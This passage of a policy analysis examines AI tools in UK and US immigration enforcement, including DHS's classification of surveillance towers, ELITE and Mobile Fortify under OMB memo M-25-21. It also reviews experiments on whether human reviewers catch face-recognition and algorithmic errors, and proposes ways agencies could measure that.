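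### Secrecy, discrimination and what people are told

In October 2026 Open Rights Group published *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a broader critique of the use of AI in British immigration. Chiusi describes systems that "operate in near-total secrecy" and build discrimination into border control. He covers IPIC, the asylum summaries, age estimation, phone searches and a tool that uses a red or green light to flag suspected sham marriages.

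The evidence of secrecy is strong. Officials have often cited national security when refusing requests for information. The public cannot find out whether Cerberus, a system meant to identify threats at the border, uses fixed rules or machine learning, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system*. Neither asylum tool is on the government's public register of the algorithms its departments use. The Home Office has said that staff are completing the records "retrospectively".

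There is less evidence of discrimination. Chiusi relies partly on the known biases of the technology and on the hostile policies it supports. These are good reasons to test IPIC and the summaries for bias, but they do not show that either tool treats one nationality worse than another. The Home Office's pilot of the summaries found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it was too small to test other groups properly. Only the Home Office has the records that could show whether the tools discriminate.

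The Home Office replies that trained caseworkers make asylum decisions and use AI only to navigate interview records and policy information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). This addresses the fear that a chatbot is refusing refugees but not the complaint about bias, because software can influence which cases and facts an official sees even when the official sincerely decides each case. Britain's borders inspector, who monitors the Home Office, has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections. The inspector had already found that the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools "were varied".

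The man in Leeds and the Ethiopian woman probably do not know that software played any part in their cases. The Home Office does not specifically tell people that IPIC has processed their data. According to Illingworth, Turley wrote in August 2026 that asylum seekers "are not specifically told AI has been used" in considering their claims.

The 2025 Act does not necessarily require the Home Office to tell them. Its four safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so if an official's involvement is meaningful, the Act gives the migrant no right to learn that software took part. The woman could in principle request the summary under her general right to see her personal data. But she would first have to suspect that it exists, and the Home Office can withhold data if releasing it would prejudice immigration control.

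## The United States: human review as a reason for lighter rules

The Home Office answers its critics by pointing out that officials take every decision. In the United States, the same argument can also exempt an agency from safeguards. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). DHS has kept dozens of AI tools out of the federal government's most strictly regulated category of AI, mostly on the ground that they only support decisions made by people.

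### What counts as "high-impact" AI

The classes come from Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output "serves as a principal basis for" a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on things such as someone's civil liberties, privacy or safety.

OMB presumes that certain uses of AI are high-impact, including face recognition and location tracking by law enforcement, and risk assessments of foreign nationals in matters such as asylum, detention and travel approval. An official who thinks a tool in one of these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The agency must normally publish a summary of the reasons.

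Before and while it uses a high-impact tool, an agency must:

- test the tool under realistic conditions;
- assess its effects on privacy and civil rights, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it and a signature from the person who accepts the risk;
- monitor it for harm;
- train the staff who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
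- give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
- let users and the public comment on it, where appropriate.

The signature partly meets Green's complaint that oversight policies let agencies avoid responsibility, because it records who accepted the risk.

Agencies had a year to comply, after which they had to stop using any high-impact tool that fell short. But a chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB and renew it every year. Pilot projects of limited scale and duration are also exempt.

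Under OMB's memorandum, a use of AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". The definition refers to output that is "a principal basis" for a decision, not "the principal basis", so a decision can rest on both an officer's judgement and a program's output. OMB confirms in a footnote that AI used in a sensitive process may fall outside the definition if its output is not a principal basis, but does not explain how to determine this. One reasonable test is whether officials would have acted the same way without the output.

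Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls the phrase a loophole because an agency can argue that a person made the final decision, however much the software influenced it. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal organisation that often sues the Trump administration. Like the EDPS, she argues that the software shapes the decision before an officer sees the output, and she adds that the officer cannot then disregard it.

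DHS used the same reasoning under a similar Biden-era policy. DHS (2024) promised to explain how it decided whether tools it had presumed to affect people's rights or safety actually did. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, objected that DHS had classed some tools as not affecting rights because a person reviewed the output, even though the information could be used in an investigation or prosecution.

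### The DHS inventory

Federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. DHS posted its 2025 list in January 2026. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses that the department classed as high-impact and 108 that it did not. Another 46 were "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact".

DHS revised the list in July 2026, three months after OMB's deadline. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), DHS moved a few more tools into the class with lighter rules. The reasons below come from FedScoop, Froude and the inventory entry for DHS's Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting (ELITE).

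| Tool | What it does | Why DHS says it is not high-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Surveillance Tower | Detects people, vehicles and animals and alerts border agents | It "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect" |
| ELITE | Extracts addresses from criminal records to produce leads for ICE | Officers "review and validate the AI-driven outputs before determining actions" |
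| Consular Consolidated Database | Searches visa applicants' data and uses face recognition to detect fraud | It is an advanced search function, not a principal basis for any decision |
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | Handles identity for CBP travellers | DHS gave no reason |

Of these entries, only ELITE's explicitly relies on review by officers. The reason given for the towers and the consular database is that the software does little, which implies that a person makes the decision.

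DHS has not applied this reasoning consistently. CBP has a tool that searches social media for security threats and grounds to refuse entry, and passes what it finds to an officer "for manual review, verification and validation". According to the entry for DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, the output is never the sole basis for a decision. Yet DHS classes this tool as high-impact. That seems right, because an officer who reads a selection of someone's posts depends heavily on the tool that chose them. The same could be true of an officer using the consular database.

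The July revision also made some tools harder to scrutinise. CBP deleted the safeguard entries for its mobile identity tool when it moved the tool to the lighter class. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that when DHS decides a system is lower risk, "the file gets thinner". ICE also deleted the safeguard entries for its licence plate tool and relabelled it as a pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. According to another entry, ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews for a year before the inventory listed it as deployed.

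The inventory is still useful, because outsiders can read DHS's reasons and dispute them. They can also see when the department changes a classification, as it did when it moved an airport screening tool into the high-impact class.

### Surveillance towers: detection, alert and dispatch

Suppose a man crosses from Mexico into the New Mexico desert at night. A camera on a tower made by Anduril, a defence company, scans the area. Its software classifies a shape in the image as probably a person and sends an alert. An agent looks at the picture and sends a patrol, which finds the man, questions him and arrests him.

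Older systems needed more human attention. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told The Markup for *The Future of Border Patrol* (2024) that CBP had spent more than twenty years hoping ground sensors would turn a camera towards whatever set them off. This never seemed to work, he said. Anduril's software can point the camera itself and detect, identify and track what it sees. CBP also wants the technology to save labour. 404 Media, an American technology news site, quotes a document about a planned tower on the Great Lakes that would provide new data "without requiring additional staffing resources".

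DHS's case is strongest when applied to the arrest itself. Agents learn from the alert only that someone is there, and they arrest the man because of what they learn when they meet him. A telescope could have led to the same arrest without being a principal basis for it.

Froude replies that a telescope shows an agent everything in view, while the tower's software selects only some of it to flag. Agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed patrols go. She concludes that the software's classification is the principal basis for sending them, and that even an encounter without an arrest can significantly affect a migrant's rights.

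Froude has the better argument about the moment of dispatch. Without the alert, no one would have sent a patrol to that part of the desert, and M-25-21 covers "actions" as well as decisions. DHS could answer that sending a patrol has no significant effect until the agents do something. That answer is reasonable for a hiker who chats with the agents and walks on, but much less so for the man, since the patrol was sent to find him.

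Froude's broader claim, that nobody can review an output without being influenced by it, applies less well to the towers. If the software mistakes a cow for a person, the agent can look at the picture and cancel the alert. But review cannot help when the software fails to detect a person. For someone lost and short of water, a missed detection may be more dangerous than a false alert.

A high-impact label would probably do little for the man after his arrest, because the alert about him was correct. It would be more useful earlier, because CBP would have to test how often the software misses people, and an impact assessment could examine whether migrants take more dangerous routes to avoid the towers.

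### ELITE: finding an address

ICE has used ELITE, an app supplied by the data analysis company Palantir, since June 2025. It uses large language models to extract addresses from documents such as warrants and rap sheets (records of a person's arrests and convictions), so that officers don't have to find the addresses by hand. Officers review the leads, decide which are worth acting on and share them with other offices to coordinate operations. Froude says agents use the app to map "potential deportation targets" in an area.

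Both descriptions can be accurate. DHS classifies the AI inside the app, which it says only extracts and tidies addresses, and not the whole process of choosing whom to arrest. The map itself can run on ordinary software, but it needs addresses to be useful, so the AI affects more than the word "extraction" suggests.

Suppose ICE is looking for a man with a deportation order, and his rap sheet also lists the address of a witness. If the model picks the witness's address by mistake, an officer who opens the document can correct it. But the model might correctly copy the man's address from a six-year-old record. Checking the document would then confirm the address, and agents could arrive at the home of a family who moved in last year. To prevent that, an officer would need newer evidence of who lives there.

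DHS's reading is more convincing for ELITE than for the towers. ICE looks for a person because of a deportation order that doesn't depend on the model, and an officer can check the address in several ways. The output is still arguably a principal basis for deciding which address to visit. It may also influence who gets arrested. If ICE is looking for 200 people in a city and the model finds usable addresses for 60, officers will probably start with those 60.

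Much therefore depends on how carefully officers validate the leads, but the inventory entry gives no figures for how many they reject. DHS's argument is also partly circular. The department relies on the officers' review to justify the lighter class, but OMB does not require monitoring of tools in that class, so no one may learn whether the review works. If DHS measured how often officers rejected bad addresses, it could defend the classification with evidence.

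### Mobile Fortify: a face match on the street

DHS accepts that Mobile Fortify, the face-recognition app used by ICE and CBP agents, is high-impact. The app has been in use since May 2025. ICE told officers in an email to use it on people whose identity they do not know, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

With DHS's *Mobile Fortify* app, an agent uses a phone camera to capture someone's face, fingerprints or identity document. According to its entry, the app sends the data to CBP, whose systems compare them with government records and return "possible matches" and biographical details. The Japanese company NEC supplies the matching technology. ICE does not own the models and did not test them.

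According to user manuals described in 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, the app can show an agent a person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) gives a much higher figure than 200 million for the face images in the databases the app draws on.

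A larger database produces more false matches because each stored face is another chance for a mistake. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in ten billion comparisons. Searching 200 million images would then produce, on average, two false matches for every 100 people scanned, and searching 1.2 billion would produce twelve.

ICE has described the results as more certain than "possible matches". Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials told lawmakers that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to Raw Story's *'Frightening': DHS says people can't refuse scanning by ICE's facial recognition app*, he said the officials also told them that an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person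 as an alien. This is Thompson's account of a briefing, not the text of an instruction to agents. But an agent who believed a match was definitive would have little reason to question it.

ICE is partly right about birth certificates. They carry no photograph, so an agent cannot be sure that the person holding one is the person named on it. That uncertainty is a reason to look for more evidence, but it does not justify treating the app as conclusive. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, pointed out in a coalition letter that CBP, which developed the app, does not treat face recognition as definitive. When there is a problem with a match, CBP checks other sources such as federal identity documents.

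The app can identify a person correctly and still show the wrong legal status. Suppose a woman entered the United States on a student visa and later became a citizen. The app may recognise her from the old visa photograph and display a record that nobody has updated. Her citizenship papers would reveal the error at once, but only if the agent was willing to read them.

The best-documented misidentification happened in Oregon in October 2025. Agents scanned a woman they had detained during a raid, and the app returned two different names, both wrong, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, which relied on a CBP official's testimony. Two different names for one face should warn any agent that at least one is wrong. The mistake would have been harder to notice if the app had returned the same wrong name twice.

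Agents used the app throughout Operation Metro Surge, a campaign in Minnesota in early 2026 that led to an estimated 4,000 arrests. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) argues that the app's effects fall unevenly by race. DHS's inventory entry for the app can't be used to test that claim because it contains no error rates for any group.

### Refusing a scan

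An internal DHS document obtained for 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* confirms that people cannot decline a scan and that photographs, including those of US citizens, are kept for 15 years. Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight* reports that DHS stores the record whether or not the app finds a match. ICE had not published a separate privacy assessment for the app. It relied on a 2019 assessment of a database of people it already knew, which does not fit an app used on strangers in the street.

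A traveller who dislikes an e-gate may be able to use a staffed desk, but a person stopped on the street by armed agents has no such alternative. Her protection depends almost entirely on what the agents do with the AI system's result and whether she can contest it later.

In January 2026, eight months after agents began using the app, ICE still listed the app's testing, impact assessment, operator training, fail-safe and appeal process as "in-progress". By July DHS had filled in most of the missing safeguard information for its high-impact tools. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had been happening since April, when OMB's rules required agencies to stop using tools that did not comply. The high-impact label therefore did little to protect the people agents scanned in the app's first months, when it had no finished impact assessment or appeal process.

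Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE plans to give its face-recognition app, which checks immigration status, to potentially more than a thousand other law enforcement agencies. Local police officers would probably have less experience of immigration law than ICE agents, and so be less able to interpret an immigration record or spot one that is out of date.

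### The lawsuits

The Oregon woman, whom court papers call M-J-M-A, became the lead plaintiff in a case about arrests without warrants. In February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered agents in Oregon to stop making such arrests unless they first decide, in each case, that the person is likely to escape before they can get a warrant. The government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

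The order is about arrests, but it also limits how agents can use face recognition matches. A correct match may show that someone is in the country unlawfully, but it cannot show that she will flee, so the agent has to consider other information about her.

Illinois and Chicago challenged the app more directly in *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*, a January 2026 lawsuit that also contests immigration raids around Chicago. They object to the scanning of people without warrants, consent or individual suspicion, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. They also complain that DHS has rolled back a 2023 directive that set department-wide rules for face recognition. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, and Judge Sara Ellis scheduled a ruling for 30 July 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation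 Clearinghouse lists the case as ongoing.

Other suits concern what happens to the records afterwards. In July 2026 three people who had observed immigration raids sued DHS, alleging that it illegally recorded them and then revoked their membership of trusted traveller programmes, which speed approved people through border checks (Raw Story, *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces*, 2026). *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) reports that records from a suit by observers in Maine show how information ICE holds on a person can reach CBP's border screening. An airport officer could then treat a traveller with suspicion because of an encounter the officer knows nothing about, and the traveller may not know what information the officer has seen.

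### When ICE removed "release" from the options

ICE's older detention tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, shows that an officer's power to override software may matter little when the agency controls both the software and the policy. ICE introduced the tool nationally in 2013. It used facts such as a person's criminal record and family ties to rate the risk that they would flee or endanger others, and recommended whether to detain them. Officers could override the recommendation.

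In 2017, under the first Trump administration, ICE removed "release" from the recommendations the tool could make. After that, the tool could only recommend detention or leave the choice to a supervisor, though officers kept the formal power to release people.

According to figures obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union, between 2013 and June 2017 ICE's New York office released about 47 per cent of the people whom the tool rated as low risk. From then until September 2019, it released about 3 per cent. Those not released stayed in detention at least until a judge could hear their case.

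In 2020 the union and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, sued the head of the New York office in *Velesaca v. Decker*. They argued that the office had adopted a policy of releasing almost nobody, although immigration law requires an individual decision in each case. That spring, Judge Alvin Hellerstein found that they were likely to win and ordered the office to stop applying the policy and assess people individually.

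The figures do not prove that the software change caused the fall. If managers wanted nearly everyone detained, officers might have detained them even if the tool had kept recommending release. Officers had not reliably protected people in the earlier period either, since more than half of those rated low risk stayed in detention. The case is better evidence that people can make a decision automatically even when a computer does not make it for them.

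This exposes a weakness in the "principal basis" test. ICE could plausibly have argued that the tool was not a principal basis for detention in New York because the office's policy determined the outcome. Settling that argument either way would not have helped the people in detention. They needed someone to examine their individual circumstances, and the court ordered this without having to decide how much the software mattered.

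ICE has also retired a later risk tool, the Hurricane Score, after more than seven years of use. The tool rated people from one to five on how likely they were to disappear while living in the community. The July 2026 inventory lists it as high-impact and retired.

### The same tools under American and European rules

The EU classifies a system by its intended purpose, and under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person cannot lower the class. Under OMB's memo M-25-21, classification depends instead on how much the system's output contributes to a decision. The memo can be read strictly, but as DHS applies it, the department can treat an officer's involvement as evidence that the output matters less.

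| Tool | DHS's classification | Likely class under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Tower that directs patrols to people | Not high-impact | High-risk |
| Software that extracts addresses for arrests | Not high-impact | Depends on whether it only prepares material or also profiles people |
| App that searches a database for a stranger's face | High-impact | High-risk |

The man in the desert would therefore have more formal protection in Europe. The agency would have to assess how the system might harm people like him and assign trained staff with the authority to override the tower's alerts. In the United States, DHS's classification means that M-25-21 requires neither. The family at the wrong address might be no better off under European rules, because a provider could argue that extracting an address is a minor preparatory task. That argument would fail if the software also evaluated the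 people it helped to find.

The app that misread the woman's face would be classed as "high-impact" under American policy and "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. American policy offers her a human review and a chance to appeal, but only "when appropriate", and DHS has already declared an appeal process "not applicable" to its newly upgraded airport screening tool. The AI Act offers neither, though Article 86 would entitle her to an explanation of a serious decision based on the match.

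The American rules are currently ahead of the EU's in timing and openness. OMB's compliance deadline passed in April 2026, while most of the AI Act's duties do not yet bind border agencies. DHS publishes its list of tools and many of its reasons for classifying them as it does, but the EU will keep its register of migration systems closed to the public. Froude could dispute the classification of the towers because DHS had published it.

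M-25-21 is a White House instruction to agencies, which a later administration can rewrite without Congress. It also contains no procedure for a migrant to challenge a tool's classification. Anyone ICE arrests because of a bad lead or a false match has to contest the arrest or detention itself, as M-J-M-A and José Velesaca did, and needs a lawyer to do so before ICE deports them.

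## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

When ICE detains someone because of a false match, a traveller gets a false hit, or an asylum seeker's summary leaves out an arrest, someone needs to notice the mistake. Psychologists have measured how often reviewers do. They have worked mostly with faces because experimenters can know for certain whether two photographs show the same person, while nobody can check visa risk scores with similar certainty.

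### Passport officers and unfamiliar faces

When an e-gate rejects a traveller, an officer compares her face with her passport photograph. This is much harder with a stranger than with a friend, and people tend to underestimate the difficulty because they can recognise a friend even in a blurry picture.

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues tested staff at the Sydney passport office, who compare faces as part of their job. In the first test, 34 students went from desk to desk and handed numbered cards to 30 officers. When an officer typed in the number, a laptop showed a photograph either of that student or of another student who looked similar. The officer had ten seconds to decide which. Officers wrongly accepted 14 per cent of the false photographs and wrongly rejected 6 per cent of the genuine ones.

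In some ways the test was easier than real work. The photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers had to pick each lookalike from a group of 17 students. A real impostor can look for a passport whose owner resembles him.

Two years later the researchers used pairs of photographs to test 27 officers against 38 students with no experience of the job. The officers took much longer over each pair but were not clearly more accurate. When both photographs showed the same person, the two groups together recognised this only 71 per cent of the time. This kind of mistake puts genuine travellers at risk. If a traveller's passport photograph is years old and the gate has already rejected her, the officer who is supposed to correct the error may repeat it.

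The officers had done the job for more than eight years on average, but length of service did not predict accuracy in any of the tests. Nearly all of them had taken a short course in comparing faces feature by feature. White and colleagues suggest that officers fail to improve because they rarely find out whether they were right. Aptitude made far more difference than experience. Some officers made no mistakes, while others scored below 70 per cent on tasks where guessing would score 50. A border agency might therefore gain more from testing people before giving them this work than from training those who already do it.

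### Choosing from a list of lookalikes

Other systems search a database and return the faces most similar to the one in front of the camera, as Mobile Fortify does with its "possible matches". White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, recreated this task with real Australian passport photographs and the software that passport staff used. The software searched more than a million images and returned the eight closest to the applicant's. In half of the lists, an older photograph of the applicant replaced one of the eight. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or answer that none of the faces matched.

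| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public and students | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review these lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "none of them" every time would have scored 50 per cent, slightly better than the staff who did this job daily.

The reviewer's task is hard because the software picks, from a million strangers, the eight who most resemble the applicant. These are the people a reviewer is most likely to confuse with her. A bigger database contains closer lookalikes, so an agency that expands its database makes the reviewer's job harder and also produces more false matches.

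The specialists' results give some grounds for optimism. They picked the wrong person much less often than the other groups, although they overlooked the applicant about as often. They spent more of their day comparing faces, had more training, and could discuss cases with colleagues. But the study included only seven specialists, and it cannot separate learned skill from natural ability.

Children are even harder to identify than adults. In an earlier experiment with 36 students, accuracy was 45 per cent for adult faces and 39 per cent for children aged 6 to 13, even though less time had passed between the children's photographs. A border officer trying to identify an unaccompanied ten-year-old from a photograph taken at age four therefore has good reason to doubt their own judgement.

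Half of the lists in these experiments contained the right person, but real impostors are much rarer. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, and people who search for something rare tend to overlook it. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* (2024) reports that software can help people catch rare mismatches but can also bias its users.

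Screen layout also affects how often people pick the wrong face. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, copied the system that Italian police use, which always returns 50 candidates whether or not the suspect is among them. The 180 untrained participants studied a face for five seconds and then looked for it in the list. When the face was absent, they made fewer false identifications if the screen showed a larger group of faces together than if it showed four or one at a time. Studies of eyewitness line-ups, however, have generally found fewer false identifications when faces are shown one by one. An agency would be wise to test its own screens before adopting a rule from another setting.

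### When the machine has already answered

Participants in the Australian experiments never saw the software's decision, although a border officer usually does. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland twelve pairs of similar-looking faces on paper, with no time limit. Some volunteers saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people" and read that a computer or another human had made that decision. A control group saw no labels. The results exclude 33 volunteers who failed a simple check with celebrity faces.

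| Label beside the pair | Different people judged to be the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The researchers analysed these answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they want before they say yes. The volunteers could tell faces apart about equally well with or without labels, but the labels changed how alike two faces had to look before the volunteers called them a match. This is evidence against earlier researchers' suspicion that the labels simply distracted people from the faces.

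Suppose software wrongly matches 1,000 travellers with people on a watchlist. At the rates in this experiment, reviewers who read "same person" would confirm 250 of the matches, and reviewers who saw only the faces would confirm 190. Chance could explain part of that gap. Chance is less likely to explain the gap between the two labels, where the error rate was 25 per cent for reviewers who read "same person" and 17 per cent for those who read the other label.

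Half of the volunteers who saw a given pair were shown a wrong label, so following the labels could not improve accuracy on average. Real software is right far more often, so an officer who is swayed by its answer will usually be swayed towards the correct one. Human labels swayed the volunteers as much as computer labels did, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than said they distrusted a computer's. A second officer who sees a colleague's answer may therefore be no more independent than one who sees the software's.

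Telling reviewers to ignore the machine does not seem to stop it from influencing them. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed participants face pairs with labels that were right for 60 per cent of the pairs, wrong for 20 per cent and undecided for the rest. Participants did better when the label was right and worse when it was wrong, even after being told to disregard it.

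A newer experiment, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), comes closer to the conditions at a busy passport desk. The participants were 129 members of the American public. For each of 78 pairs of faces, they looked for two, five or ten seconds, gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They were told, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time, so it was wrong on six of the 78 pairs.

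Participants were right 65.3 per cent of the time by themselves and 78.9 per cent after seeing the system's verdict. They switched from a wrong answer to the system's right one 1,513 times, and from a right answer to the system's wrong one only 138 times. They relied on the system more when they had less time. Even with its advice, they did worse than the system alone. They got about 16 of the 78 pairs wrong, compared with its six, so at least ten of their mistakes came from rejecting a correct verdict.

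Travellers should therefore benefit when officers who used to compare faces unaided get advice from good software. But if an agency adds officers to catch the mistakes of software it would otherwise rely on alone, this experiment suggests that the officers will make more mistakes than they correct.

That conclusion holds for a person who has only the same two pictures. In this experiment, the pictures were gone by the time the verdict appeared. A border officer can get information the software doesn't have by taking fingerprints, asking for a second document or calling the university where a traveller claims to study. So an officer who doubts a match should spend time collecting other evidence, and an agency that gives officers only a screen and a "confirm" button wastes most of what they could contribute.

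People and software can also be more accurate together if neither sees the other's answer first. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) describes earlier research in which combining the separate judgements of one facial examiner and an algorithm produced perfect accuracy on the test. However, most border officers are not specialist facial examiners.

Hua and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had probably never matched faces professionally, and call for studies with experienced staff. Until those exist, the Sydney results are the best reason to expect ordinary officers to do no better than the public.

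### Scores, advice and stereotypes

Visa scores and risk flags call for a different kind of judgement, and the relevant evidence comes from outside border and migration control. Two political scientists tested for both automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants judged teachers after reading a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others.

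Participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, and the researchers concluded that they had found no automation bias, which they defined as giving extra weight to advice because a machine produced it. People could still follow bad advice from both sources, so a reviewer might uphold a false flag against a traveller.

In the second experiment, participants showed selective adherence, meaning they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that people often stereotype negatively. Again, whether the advice came from a human or an algorithm made no difference. The participants in the first two experiments were members of the public. The pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which tested 1,345 civil servants.

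The researchers suggest that the civil servants were on their guard because they took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public in other ways, or the earlier finding may have been partly due to chance. Visa officers resemble the third group more than the first two, so these experiments are a reason to check whether officers accept flags more readily for some nationalities, but they are not evidence that officers do.

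In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of software that recommends where to expect crime. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Such officers could overrule a bad recommendation, but they could also overrule a fair one that contradicted a prejudice.

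Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked about 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking, in Italy and Germany, to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whichever AI gave it. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality.

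The EU Policy Lab (2025), which is part of the same research centre, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The evidence is good for hiring and lending, because the participants were professionals in those fields. Border control differs in that a visa officer may lawfully treat nationalities differently in some respects, which makes unlawful discrimination harder to recognise. The participants also tended to put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair. An officer whose managers worry more about overstays than about wrongful refusals might do the same, though nobody tested this.

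These professionals departed from the AI's advice in 45 per cent of cases, but they did so as often when the system was fair as when it was biased.

### Two offices with the same override rate

Agencies and their critics both cite override rates. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. This figure may mean that officers were accepting its assessments without thinking, or that the tool was usually right.

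The rate at which reviewers override software recommendations doesn't show how many errors they catch. In a hypothetical example, two visa offices each receive 10,000 recommendations from the same software, 500 of them wrong, and reviewers in each office override 400. Both offices have an override rate of 4%, regardless of how many of the overridden recommendations were wrong.

In the first office, 350 of the overrides correct a wrong recommendation and 50 overturn a right one. The reviewers miss 150 errors and add 50, which leaves 200 errors. In the second office, only 40 overrides correct a wrong recommendation and 360 overturn a right one. The reviewers there miss 460 errors and add 360, which leaves 820.

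| | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0% |
| First office | 350 | 50 | 200 | 4% |
| Second office | 40 | 360 | 820 | 4% |
| Overrides chosen at random | 20 | 380 | 860 | 4% |

Reviewers in the second office find twice as many errors as they would by picking files at random. They still add more errors than they fix, because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 and reviewers have many more chances to override a right one. Review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct.

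The count treats all errors alike, which a migrant might object to. If each of the 40 corrections in the second office saved a family from a wrongful refusal, and each of the 360 bad overrides let in a short-term visitor who then overstayed by a week, the review could still be worth having. If the 360 were refusals of people whom the software had rightly recommended for approval, the review would do serious harm. An office therefore needs to count wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately.

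### What an agency can measure instead

The most direct method is to plant test cases. Airports already do this with software called Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and then tells the screener whether she spotted it. White and colleagues proposed something similar for face recognition, by inserting known matches into candidate lists. If each visa office in the example received 100 planted errors that were as hard to spot as the real ones, the first would catch about 70 and the second about 8. The agency would also need to plant correct recommendations, to measure how often reviewers wrongly overturn them.

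Planted cases work best where the agency knows the right answer. It can pair a traveller's photograph with a stranger's, attach another person's overstay to an invented visa application, or remove an arrest from a summary of a fictional asylum interview. Removing the arrest would test whether a caseworker notices an omission, which the Home Office's pilot did not test. A wrong estimate of overstay risk is much harder to plant, because nobody can say what the right estimate would be. Tests also change behaviour. Screeners who expect a fake weapon every hour probably watch more closely, which is good for safety but means their results may overstate how well they would do without the tests.

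A second method is to have officers record their own view before they see the software's. Hua and colleagues needed such first answers to count how often the system misled people. In a visa office, the same record would show how often a flag led an officer to refuse an application they had intended to approve. Writing down a first view takes time, so an office might require it only for a random sample of files. The method can't reveal the influence of software that has already selected which files an officer sees.

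Time per case is easy to record and can expose a sham review, since nobody reads a 50-page transcript in three minutes. But a longer review is not necessarily better, as the officers in Sydney were slower and only barely more accurate.

An agency should also compare overrides by nationality. Suppose reviewers clear 30 per cent of flagged Canadians and 10 per cent of flagged Nigerians. The reviewers may be applying a stereotype, or the software may wrongly flag Canadians more often. To find out which, the agency could give reviewers invented files that differ only in nationality. If they still clear three times as many Canadians, the gap comes from the reviewers' own judgements.

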